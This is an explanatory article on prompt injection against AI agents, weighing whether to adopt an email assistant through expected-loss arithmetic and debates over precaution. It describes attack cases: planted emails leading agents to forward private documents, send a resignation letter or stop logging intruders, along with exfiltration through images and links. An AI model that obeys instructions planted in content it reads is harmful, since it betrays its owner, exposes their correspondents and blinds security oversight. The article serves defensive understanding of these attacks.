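# Whether to Worry about Hypothetical Prompt Injection before Adopting a New AI Agent Tool

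## Prompt injection and the decision to adopt an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the model receives as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. The name dates from 2022, and for a while the results were mostly comic. In *Prompt injection* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison got a translation program to answer in the English of an eighteenth-century pirate and admitted that this did little harm. He was concerned about developers who had started to connect models to tools because, he wrote, tools turn prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

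An agent is a language model with tools that let it send mail, run code or operate a browser. People who are offered one disagree about how much prompt injection should deter them. Researchers have shown many working attacks, but there are few public reports of people losing something to one. Installing the agent may let a stranger use the buyer's accounts, while refusing it means giving up the work it would have done.

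An assistant that can read and send email is a concrete example of the choice. In March 2023, Justin Alvey built a prototype that ran on his phone, took spoken requests, searched his email for answers and sent the replies he dictated. A fuller version reads the whole mailbox, summarizes new messages, drafts answers and sends them from the owner's address, which saves the owner time every morning. But the mailbox also holds invoices, medical letters and password-reset emails, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it by sending an email.

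### One sequence of text

An agent's model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The sequence starts with the maker's standing instructions, followed by the user's request, such as to summarize this morning's mail. The model then writes a call to the mail tool, and ordinary software around the model fetches the messages and adds their text to the end of the sequence. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, one token is added, and the process repeats. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the parts as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

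Makers label their own text, the user's text and tool output in the sequence, and train the model to rank them, so that it uses fetched material to inform its answer and never as instructions. But the labels are also tokens, and they work only by making some continuations more likely than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary.

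SQL injection is a related flaw in older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the field's content so that the database never interprets the content as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no place for such a barrier, because inside it there is only ever a "next token". The NCSC, the UK government's advisory body on computer security, published his assessment on 8 December 2025.

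*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much the labels affect where a model takes text to have come from. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of several models. They used ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in each label in turn, so that a probe could learn only the trace a label leaves. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the labels determined how the models represented the text, the probes should have classified it as tool output. Across four models, the probes instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

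A further test linked this to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probes scored the planted request as least like user text, and 70% when they scored it as most like user text. The researchers deliberately varied the framing to produce that spread, so neither figure estimates a rate in ordinary use. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

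Training against known attacks helps, but the protection may not extend to unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues think that current models mostly recognize familiar attacks and do not track where the text came from. Consistent with this, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one over and over.

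### Who supplies the instruction

In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to persuade it to break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, a term from Kai Greshake and his team, the attacker has no access to the system and instead places the instruction in something the agent will fetch or receive. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that leads a recruiter's screening model to approve it. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point uses the example of an assistant that reads and sorts email. The owner of such an assistant has little to fear from direct injection, since nobody else types requests to it. Willison calls most direct injection jailbreaking rather than prompt injection, and says that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a problem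 of embarrassing answers.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Willison (2026) distinguishes an agent that deletes the wrong files or clears a production database from one into which someone has smuggled instructions, and he worries more about the smuggled instructions. The distinction affects what users can learn from experience. Someone who uses a mailbox assistant for a month learns how often it misfiles a message or answers the wrong person, but learns very little about injection if nobody sends a hostile message that month.

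Some cases fit neither description well. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a coding agent to run harmful code from a download, and a reader objected that the agent had not followed a planted instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack. In another case, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly counted as injection either, because Meta had given the bot that power and the hackers simply used it.

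### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the most dangerous combination of capabilities the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that someone other than its user or maker could have written. Sending private data to an attacker is usually called exfiltration. The mailbox assistant has all three capabilities by design, since it reads a private archive, receives mail from strangers, and can send mail out.

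Suppose a stranger sends an email assistant a message meant to extract the owner's tax documents. Any one of three restrictions would stop the theft. If the assistant works on a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters, the message may still take control of it, but there are no tax documents to send. If it reads only mail that the owner wrote, the message never reaches it. If it has no way to send data out, it may find the documents but can't pass them on. This last restriction requires more than blocking outgoing mail, because, as Willison notes, loading an image or offering a link can also carry data out.

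Other harms remain possible. The assistant on the newsletter mailbox can still send a false invoice in its owner's name. The assistant without an outside channel can delete messages or leave a payment deadline out of its summary, and the assistant that reads only the owner's mail can still make its own mistakes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email led the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser, to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. No data left the mailbox. Merveille told Clubic about a company that had agents review its security logs. Intruders put an instruction into web traffic that the logs recorded, and an agent stopped logging their activity for a while. In documentation that Willison quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection could still affect ChatGPT's behavior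 or the accuracy of its answer in Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts outbound requests.

### Whether anyone can fix it

In a signed blog post, David C writes that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection was. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can steer into misusing the authority it has been given. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that this one is beyond repair. He therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly with conventional software that limits what the model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk.

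Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This statement deserves some weight because OpenAI sells the agent. In the same post, OpenAI said it expects the risk to keep falling as it trains its models against an automated attacker. Both statements predate the models of 2026. Willison, who is not optimistic about prompt injection, wrote in June that the laboratories' training appears to make attacks much harder. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

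Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no complete fix can exist inside the model. Imagine an ideal judge who examines the model's internal representation of a passage and must say whether the passage came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The judge's lowest possible error rate is

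$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted passages produce the same spread of representations and 1 when the two spreads never overlap. With an invented value of 0.98, the judge errs once in a hundred cases. Any overlap leaves some error.

The formula is standard statistics, and the argument depends on whether the overlap exists. It does exist for single words, since "write" has the same starting representation in the maker's instructions as in an email. Pant and colleagues assume it also exists in the deeper layers, where the context has already shaped the representation. The property they set out to prove unattainable is that a model's decisions stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding. This is not quite the same as safety from injection, because a model that obeyed every planted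 instruction in every encoding would also have this property. The preprint therefore gives the NCSC's pessimism some support but does not prove it right. Its claim excludes designs in which separate software outside the model authorizes each action.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not remove all the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation, "if attainable", as an open research problem, and notes that hostile data can still corrupt the details of an action when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a false account number in an email could end up in a payment that the owner did request.

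None of this shows how large the remaining risk is. The risk may be small enough to accept even if nobody can eliminate it, just as most people accept the risk of fraud when they use email. But a buyer who plans to wait for a complete fix has no reason to expect one.

### Four senses of "hypothetical"

People who call an injection risk hypothetical may mean any of four things.

The attack may be one that someone has described but nobody has tried. In 2023, for example, Willison asked what Alvey's prototype would do with a hostile email.

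In a proof of concept, a researcher shows that an attack works without a real victim. In January 2026 Willison described one against the email assistant Superhuman. A single planted email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial and medical, to a form that an attacker could read. The company issued a fix.

In other cases, real attackers may be trying prompt injection "in the wild" with no known success. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at agents, which is evidence of intent more than of use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives figures from the security vendor Ox Security, which collected software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or the related practice of tool poisoning appeared in 22%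 of the MCP servers (connectors that link agents to outside services) and 26% of the "skills" (add-ons for agents) that Ox Security flagged. These percentages cover only components already under suspicion, and the presence of a planted instruction doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

Finally, the attack may have harmed someone. In early 2026, an attacker published a tampered release of the coding tool Cline after a researcher had reported an injection flaw. The release did nothing worse than install another program.

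Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. OpenAI's post gives "a hypothetical example" of an email that leads an agent to forward tax documents, and later shows a planted email taking over a working agent. A reader who stopped at the first example could think that such attacks might not work. Switching senses can also make the danger seem greater. Willison heads one passage "This is a very common problem", but his evidence is researchers' reports of vulnerabilities, almost all of which the vendors fixed promptly. The reports show that researchers often found vulnerabilities, but they are weak evidence of how common victims were.

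The same facts can support opposite advice. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia discusses attacks that plant false information or instructions in the memory an assistant keeps between sessions. Researchers have demonstrated the technique, but attackers do not yet use it widely, and Kasabji concludes that organizations have time to prepare. A buyer who wants the tool this week could as easily conclude that there is no hurry to prepare.

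Which of the four senses of "hypothetical" applies to an attack also depends on the product. The Cline flaw was in an agent that read public bug reports. For the owner of a mailbox assistant, it is evidence only that attackers sometimes exploit a published weakness. Readers can check a claim that an attack is or is not hypothetical if it includes the entry point, the agent's access and the loss.

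### What an early adopter gains and hands over

Many people adopt an agent before that argument is settled. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on users' own devices and works through the messaging channels they already have. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Willison (2026) reported that by 15 February 2026, less than three months after the first commit, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 stars by 26 August and calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure interest, and far fewer people may run the program.

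The gains from using an agent are immediate and personal. Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, says that agents do his work while he plays with his three small children. Val Alexander, another maintainer, describes people who give up sleep because they can now do in a night what used to take a week. These accounts come from people who help build the program, and they don't include measurements.

In return, the user gives software on their own machine access to their messages, including text from other people, and to whatever files and accounts they allow. The user also becomes partly responsible for limiting what the agent can do. Users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, but looser restrictions exposed the project to security incidents. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience with a safe default.

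People offered a mailbox assistant respond in roughly four ways. Some refuse because they think a program that strangers can command should not have access to private mail, however much time it saves. Some wait for better defences or a clearer record, and answer their own mail in the meantime. Others adopt it with limits, such as letting it draft messages but not send them. And some adopt it freely, because they are sure it will save time and nobody they know has lost anything.

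## How to weigh a possible attack against a practical benefit

A buyer considering a mailbox assistant can compare the expected loss from attacks with the value of the time the assistant saves. Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Considering both probability and loss matters because two people can agree about every attack that researchers have demonstrated and still disagree about installing the assistant. One may think that a hostile email will hardly ever arrive, while the other is thinking of what a thief could do with the archive.

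### Expected yearly loss

For an agent that reads other people's text, the buyer needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of untrusted items the agent reads in a year
- *a*, the share of those items that carry a hostile instruction aimed at an agent of this kind
- *s*, the chance that such an instruction works
- *d*, the mean loss from an attack that works

Their product is the expected loss for the year:

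$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times a \times s \times d$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the mailbox receives 20,000 emails a year from other people and companies, about 55 a day. If one in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction, the assistant will read two a year. If each has a 1% chance of working, the owner should expect 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If each successful attack costs $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. This is an average, and in almost every year the owner would lose nothing.

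*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) uses the same structure for a firm that protects a set of records. It multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds and the money lost if it does. For an agent, it helps to split the probability of an attack into *N* and *a*, because the owner can count emails but has to estimate how many are hostile. The paper also points out that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be invulnerable but inaccessible. Refusing the assistant also gives up usefulness for security, though to a lesser degree.

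The multiplication overstates the loss when a second successful attack does little further damage, as when a thief copies an archive he already has. This hardly matters at low success rates. With two hostile emails a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.75%.

### The break-even success rate

The other side of the comparison is *B*, the tool's net benefit over the year. Suppose the assistant saves 120 hours that the owner values at $50 each, or $6,000, while the subscription and the time spent checking drafts cost $1,000. *B* is then $5,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar general rule that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

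Setting the expected loss equal to *B* and solving for *s* gives the break-even success rate, the rate at which the attacks cost exactly as much as the tool is worth:

$$s^{*} = \frac{B}{N \times a \times d}$$

For the mailbox, the break-even rate is 5,000 divided by (2 × 50,000), or 5%. The owner comes out ahead on average if fewer than one in twenty hostile emails succeeds. If the mailbox instead belongs to an accountant who handles clients' payments, and a successful attack costs $1 million, the break-even rate drops to 0.25%, or one in 400. An assistant that obeys 1% of hostile emails is a good purchase for the first owner, but the accountant would expect to lose $20,000 a year to save $5,000 worth of time.

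Because the quantities multiply, a tenfold error in *N*, *a* or *d* moves the break-even rate tenfold. The most important unknown is therefore the one the buyer is most likely to have badly wrong. An owner can count last year's emails and time a week of answering them, so *N* and *B* are unlikely to be off by more than a factor of two or three. The hostile share and the loss are much harder to estimate. The table shows the break-even rate for a range of values of both, with *N* and *B* unchanged. All figures are invented.

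| Hostile share of emails | $5,000 lost per success | $50,000 lost per success | $1 million lost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 100% | over 100% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% |

An entry over 100% means that the assistant pays for itself even if every hostile email succeeds. Suppose two colleagues both put the loss at $50,000, but one believes that a millionth of emails are hostile and the other a thousandth. No test of the model's resistance could change the first colleague's mind, while the second would want to see an attack success rate below one in 200. They disagree about *a*, the share of emails that are hostile, so arguing about the model's defences would not settle the matter.

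The loss from an attack depends more on the owner's circumstances than on the model. Xu and colleagues observe that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a company's data and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. They score the risk of an agent's actions on several factors and multiply by irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. In their tests, irreversibility affected the ranking of risks more than an action's reach or the uncertainty around it. The owner of a mailbox can start by listing what the assistant could do that nobody can undo, such as sending a tax return to a stranger, and leave out mistakes that can be reversed, such as misfiling a message.

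An owner who is unsure of *d* should average over the possible values instead of using the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that successful attacks cost $50,000 on average and a 10% chance that they cost $1 million. The mean is $145,000, and the break-even rate is 1.7%. Using the most likely value would give a rate of 5%.

### What an agent's work is worth

Programming is the best place to look for evidence on *B*, because programmers' tools record each step from the first line of code to the finished product. A common measure is the pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review and merge.

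Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who use auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the coding agent's requests for user approval. Anthropic sells the product and does not explain how it arrived at the figure. Customers also chose the mode themselves, so those who chose it may have been busier to begin with. The comparison is between two ways of running an agent, so it is evidence about what a user gains by giving up approvals, not about what someone without an agent would gain by adopting one.

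*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that the tools increased output by a factor of 1.46.

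Developers were not randomly assigned to the tools, and the estimated gain depends on the method. Two alternative estimates put the average gain nearer 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable site because it encouraged experiments and did not limit spending, so they suggest treating its results as an upper bound. In code repositories from before 2022, the estimated gain was about 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

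The company also paid for the extra output. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68% as automated review spread. He et al. count this change as part of the effect of adoption. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from less checking, and a human reviewer might have noticed an agent acting on a stranger's instruction. A buyer who uses the higher *B* should not combine it with an estimate of *s* or *d* that assumes careful review.

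More code is useful only if someone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of AI coding tools with a similar developer from the year before. Across all generations of tools, commits (recorded batches of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%. More new apps appeared across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and launching products. Their data do not cover software that companies build for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly.

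The choice of measure can change a decision. A buyer who valued a tool by the 180% when its real contribution was the 30% would overstate both *B* and the break-even success rate sixfold. If the 5% in the mailbox example were overstated this way, the correct rate would be about 0.8%. The email equivalent of a commit is a drafted reply, and an assistant that drafts three times as many replies may not save its owner any time.

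*B* can be negative. He and colleagues cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, and experiments that found speedups of 21 to 56% on isolated tasks. If an assistant takes more time than it saves, its user has no reason to consider the security question. The gain at the company grew with practice, from a factor of 1.51 after three months of use to 1.99 after nine, so a first-year estimate should probably be lower than an enthusiast's current one.

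### Rare and very large losses

The calculation assumes that *d* can be learned by averaging past losses, but for many computer crimes the average may be a poor guide. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) analysed three large databases of incidents at companies and other organizations and found that losses were heavy-tailed (dominated by a few enormous cases), so much so that the mean was infinite in most of their estimates.

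A Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses of this kind, makes clear how that can happen. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, governs how quickly large losses become rare. For α above 1, the mean is α*m*/(α − 1). At 1 or below, the rare large losses contribute so much that the average never settles, however many cases one collects. The table uses an invented smallest loss of $10,000 and the mailbox figures from before.

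| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | 12.5% |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 | $20,000 | infinite | 0% |

The typical victim's loss is similar in all three rows, so an owner would learn almost nothing about which row applies by asking a few victims what they lost. Data on financial losses is also scarce. In the largest database that Eling and colleagues used, 90,821 incidents since 2001 had a known number of affected accounts, but only 5,789 had a known financial loss.

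An owner can't lose more than they have and could be made to pay, and this ceiling makes the mean loss finite. The model therefore doesn't justify a break-even rate of zero, which would mean refusing any agent that could ever be hijacked. With α = 1 and a ceiling of $1 million, the mean loss is about $56,000. Raising the ceiling to $100 million raises the mean to about $102,000, so even a rough guess at the ceiling is useful in this case.

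*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses different records, complaints to the French Gendarmerie, using a different statistical method. It finds a milder tail, in which the expected loss is finite. Both works concern cybercrime in general and do not measure losses from prompt injection. They give a buyer good reason to distrust a *d* based on a few ordinary cases, but they do not supply a better figure.

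Expected loss also treats a sure loss of $5,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 as equally bad. Someone who is indifferent between the two is called risk-neutral. Gordon and Loeb assume that firms are risk-neutral, and they exclude catastrophic losses from their model because the assumption is unrealistic there. Most people are not risk-neutral about their savings. For someone with $200,000 and a 10% chance of losing $150,000 of it, the expected loss is $15,000. But if the value of wealth to them rises with its logarithm, a common assumption under which each further dollar lost hurts more, they should be willing to pay about $26,000 to remove the risk. They should therefore use a larger *d* than the dollar amount they could lose.

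### One attack, many users

A single weakness in a popular assistant could expose all of its users at once, but this need not change an individual user's expected loss. For example, 10,000 users might each have a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. If their losses are independent, about 100 people lose money every year, and the total stays close to $5 million. If they instead share one flaw, there might be a 1% chance each year that all 10,000 lose money and a 99% chance that nobody does. Each user's expected loss is $500 a year in both cases.

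The difference between independent and shared failures matters to whoever bears the total loss. A company that gives the assistant to 10,000 employees faces a steady expense if failures are independent, and a small chance of losing $500 million if they are shared. Xu and colleagues give the general result for an insurer whose customers are all exposed to a common failure with probability *q*. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches *q*(1 − *q*) times the square of the gap between the mean loss in a year with the failure and in a year without it, rather than zero.

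This affects individual owners through their insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk, and a shared flaw in a popular agent makes both harder to meet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to manage such simultaneous losses through exclusions and sub-limits, which are caps on particular kinds of loss. An owner could then be covered for an isolated theft but have too little cover, or none, for an attack that hits everyone at once. Vendors may not cover the remaining loss, since they often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, according to Xu and colleagues.

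For now, an insurance quote is mostly another person's guess at *N* × *a* × *s* × *d*. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims from AI agents to work with, and tested their pricing method on simulated customers, records of coding agents at work and data on older kinds of incident. With enough settled claims, a competitive premium would be a useful check on the arithmetic, because it would reflect a professional estimate by someone who loses money if it is too low.

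The shared flaw also makes users' reports to each other misleading. In the example, there are no victims in 99 years out of 100, but the expected loss is the same as if there were 100 victims every year.

### Losses to people who did not choose the tool

An attack on an email agent can harm people other than the mailbox's owner. Friends may have described their illnesses in emails, and clients may have sent bank details, without agreeing to let an agent read them. A hijacked agent could also send a false invoice to everyone in the address book. Gordon and Loeb define loss as the firm's own loss, and an owner who considers only personal losses also leaves out the harm to others, without noticing.

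Suppose a successful attack causes $50,000 in losses, of which the owner bears $20,000 and correspondents bear the rest. The break-even success rate is 12.5% if we count only the owner's losses, but falls to 5% if we count everyone's. If 8% of hostile emails work, the owner expects to lose $3,200 a year, less than the $5,000 benefit, so the assistant is worthwhile for the owner. But the total expected loss is $8,000, which exceeds the benefit. A fair count would also include any benefits to correspondents, such as quicker replies.

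Even if the total is correct, a moral question remains, because the gains and losses go to different people. The hours the owner saves do not compensate a friend whose medical history is now public. Some people would accept the trade if the owner promised to repair any damage, and others would ask the friend first. Someone who thinks that nobody may expose another person's secrets for convenience would reject it whatever the total. For an assistant used at a doctor's or lawyer's office, this concern could reasonably decide the question before anyone estimates the gains and losses.

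Refusing to use an AI assistant gives only partial protection. Eling and colleagues describe security as interdependent, because the security of a connected system depends on whoever makes the least effort. A person who refuses an assistant still emails people who have adopted one, and their assistants read those emails.

### Precaution and its critics

Someone inclined to refuse may object that *a* and *d* are guesses, and that multiplying them gives a result that looks more precise than it is. When a harm could be grave and nobody knows how likely it is, avoiding it may be sensible. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes as "better safe than sorry".

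The principle has weaker and stronger versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to the mailbox, this means an owner should take easy precautions even though there are few confirmed victims. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners, goes further by calling for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. By that standard, the vendor would have to show that the assistant is safe. No vendor can do this if injection is never completely solved, as the NCSC and OpenAI expect.

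In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". He argues that every choice carries risks, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. An owner who refuses the assistant still reads 20,000 emails a year personally, and may overlook a payment deadline or a hospital appointment, or fall for an ordinary fraudulent invoice that software would have flagged. A proper calculation uses the difference between adopting the assistant and refusing it, so any losses the assistant prevents belong in *B*.

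Sunstein also argues that habits of thought partly explain why the principle seems to give guidance when it does not. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a stolen archive matters more to them than the hours a tool would have saved. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and a demonstration in which an assistant hands over tax documents is memorable. Relying on examples can also make the risk hard to take seriously for someone who has never met a victim. People may also concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. These habits explain why people might misjudge the danger, but they are not evidence that it is small.

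Defenders of precaution have tried to say more exactly when it applies. One candidate is the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Adopting the mailbox assistant could end with a loss of $45,000 (the $50,000 theft less the $5,000 benefit), and refusing it ends at zero, so maximin favours refusal whether the chance of theft is one in ten or one in a billion. A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to forgone benefits by comparing each result with the best the buyer could have had in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is $5,000 for refusing and $45,000 for adopting, so this rule also favours refusal regardless of the odds. Applied consistently, either rule would also rule out many ordinary activities, including using email.

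According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where there is little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threats are credible. Working demonstrations make the theft of a mailbox's contents credible. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the person. A lawyer who answers mail comfortably and has clients' confidences in the archive meets them fairly well. Someone with a disability that makes typing painful cares a great deal about the gain, and someone whose mailbox is full of newsletters has no unacceptable outcome to fear. Under Gardiner's version, only some buyers should refuse the tool, which makes it more useful than the unrestricted rule.

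The owner of a mailbox can arguably estimate the probability of an attack, at least roughly. The owner knows *N*, researchers run tests that bear on *s*, and scans of real web pages and messages can put at least rough limits on *a*. A range from one in a million to one in a thousand is wide, but it still rules out some decisions (see the first table). *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, and mentions artificial intelligence as a possible source of such cases, but this seems too pessimistic for an attack on one mailbox.

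Valuing the loss may be harder. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* describes how people often have to act without a settled value for some of the outcomes. An owner may have no idea how to put a dollar figure on the harm from a leaked medical letter. It can then help to solve the equation for *d* instead. With two hostile emails a year and a 1% success rate, the assistant breaks even at a loss of $250,000 per successful attack. The owner then has to decide only whether the leak would be worse than losing $250,000, which is easier than naming a price.

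Most precautions cost less than refusing the tool, and Gordon and Loeb's model gives a rough idea of how much to spend on them. They assume that each further dollar of security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of functions with this property, they show that a risk-neutral firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on protection. If 5% of hostile emails work, the mailbox owner's expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the limit is $1,850. The 37% limit depends on the assumed functions and leaves out harm to others. They also found that very vulnerable information may be so expensive to protect that little or no spending on it is justified. An owner in that position can still reduce the loss itself by keeping the most sensitive messages away from the assistant, an option the model leaves out.

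### Very small probabilities

Some warnings about agents concern losses far beyond one mailbox. Someone might claim, for example, that there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year of a hijacked assistant setting off events costing $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss is then $10,000, twice the assistant's benefit, so under the formula the owner should refuse the assistant.

Nobody measured the one-in-a-billion probability. One in a trillion would be just as easy to defend, and it would reduce the expected loss to $10. It is also possible, though equally remote, that the assistant might notice a warning its tired owner would have missed and prevent a disaster of the same size. The decision should depend on how much this purchase changes the probability of disaster. If millions of people already run the same assistant, and any of them could start the chain of events, one owner's refusal hardly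 changes that probability.

Rounding every small probability down to zero is no better. As Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* puts it, assuming great harm can be as shortsighted as assuming none. In the first mailbox example, a given email has a one-in-a-million chance of being both hostile and successful. An owner who ignores risks that small will ignore the risk from each of the year's 20,000 emails, which together carry a 2% chance of a successful attack. The rule gives different answers depending on whether the owner counts risk by the email or by the year. It also fails for groups. If ten million users each dismiss a yearly risk of one in 100,000, about a hundred of them will be victims every year.

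In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts that precautions make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. A flaw that opened millions of mailboxes at once might be catastrophic in this sense, though the theft of one private mailbox is not. The vendor, large employers and governments can guard against such a flaw much better than any single buyer can.

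A buyer who hears about an unlikely disaster can compare the tool's risks and benefits with and without it. If the decision is the same either way, the disaster has no bearing on the purchase. If the decision changes, the buyer needs to specify how an attacker would get in, what access they would have and what would be lost before anyone can estimate even a rough probability.

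## How often agents meet hostile instructions

The break-even calculation depends on *a*, the share of items an agent reads that contain a hostile instruction. Reasonable estimates of *a* can differ by a factor of a thousand. Nearly all the measurements come from the public web, because researchers can search web pages but not other people's mail.

The security company Kaspersky made an early attempt to find prompt injections in 2024, described on its research site Securelist. Its analysts searched the web for well-known injection phrases, then checked the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. They gathered just under a thousand pages containing such wording. On these pages, job applicants were trying to impress screening software, companies were promoting products, artists were protesting against AI, and social media users were mocking suspected bots. The analysts found no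 spam email or scam page that used injection for a malicious purpose, but security companies have since found scam pages that do.

### A count of the public web

The largest count so far is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The searched portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

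A matching phrase is weak evidence of prompt injection, because tutorials and news articles about it contain the same phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, individually or in groups of near-identical ones, and kept those that served as instructions to a model. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in the archive, and those they kept were spread over 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

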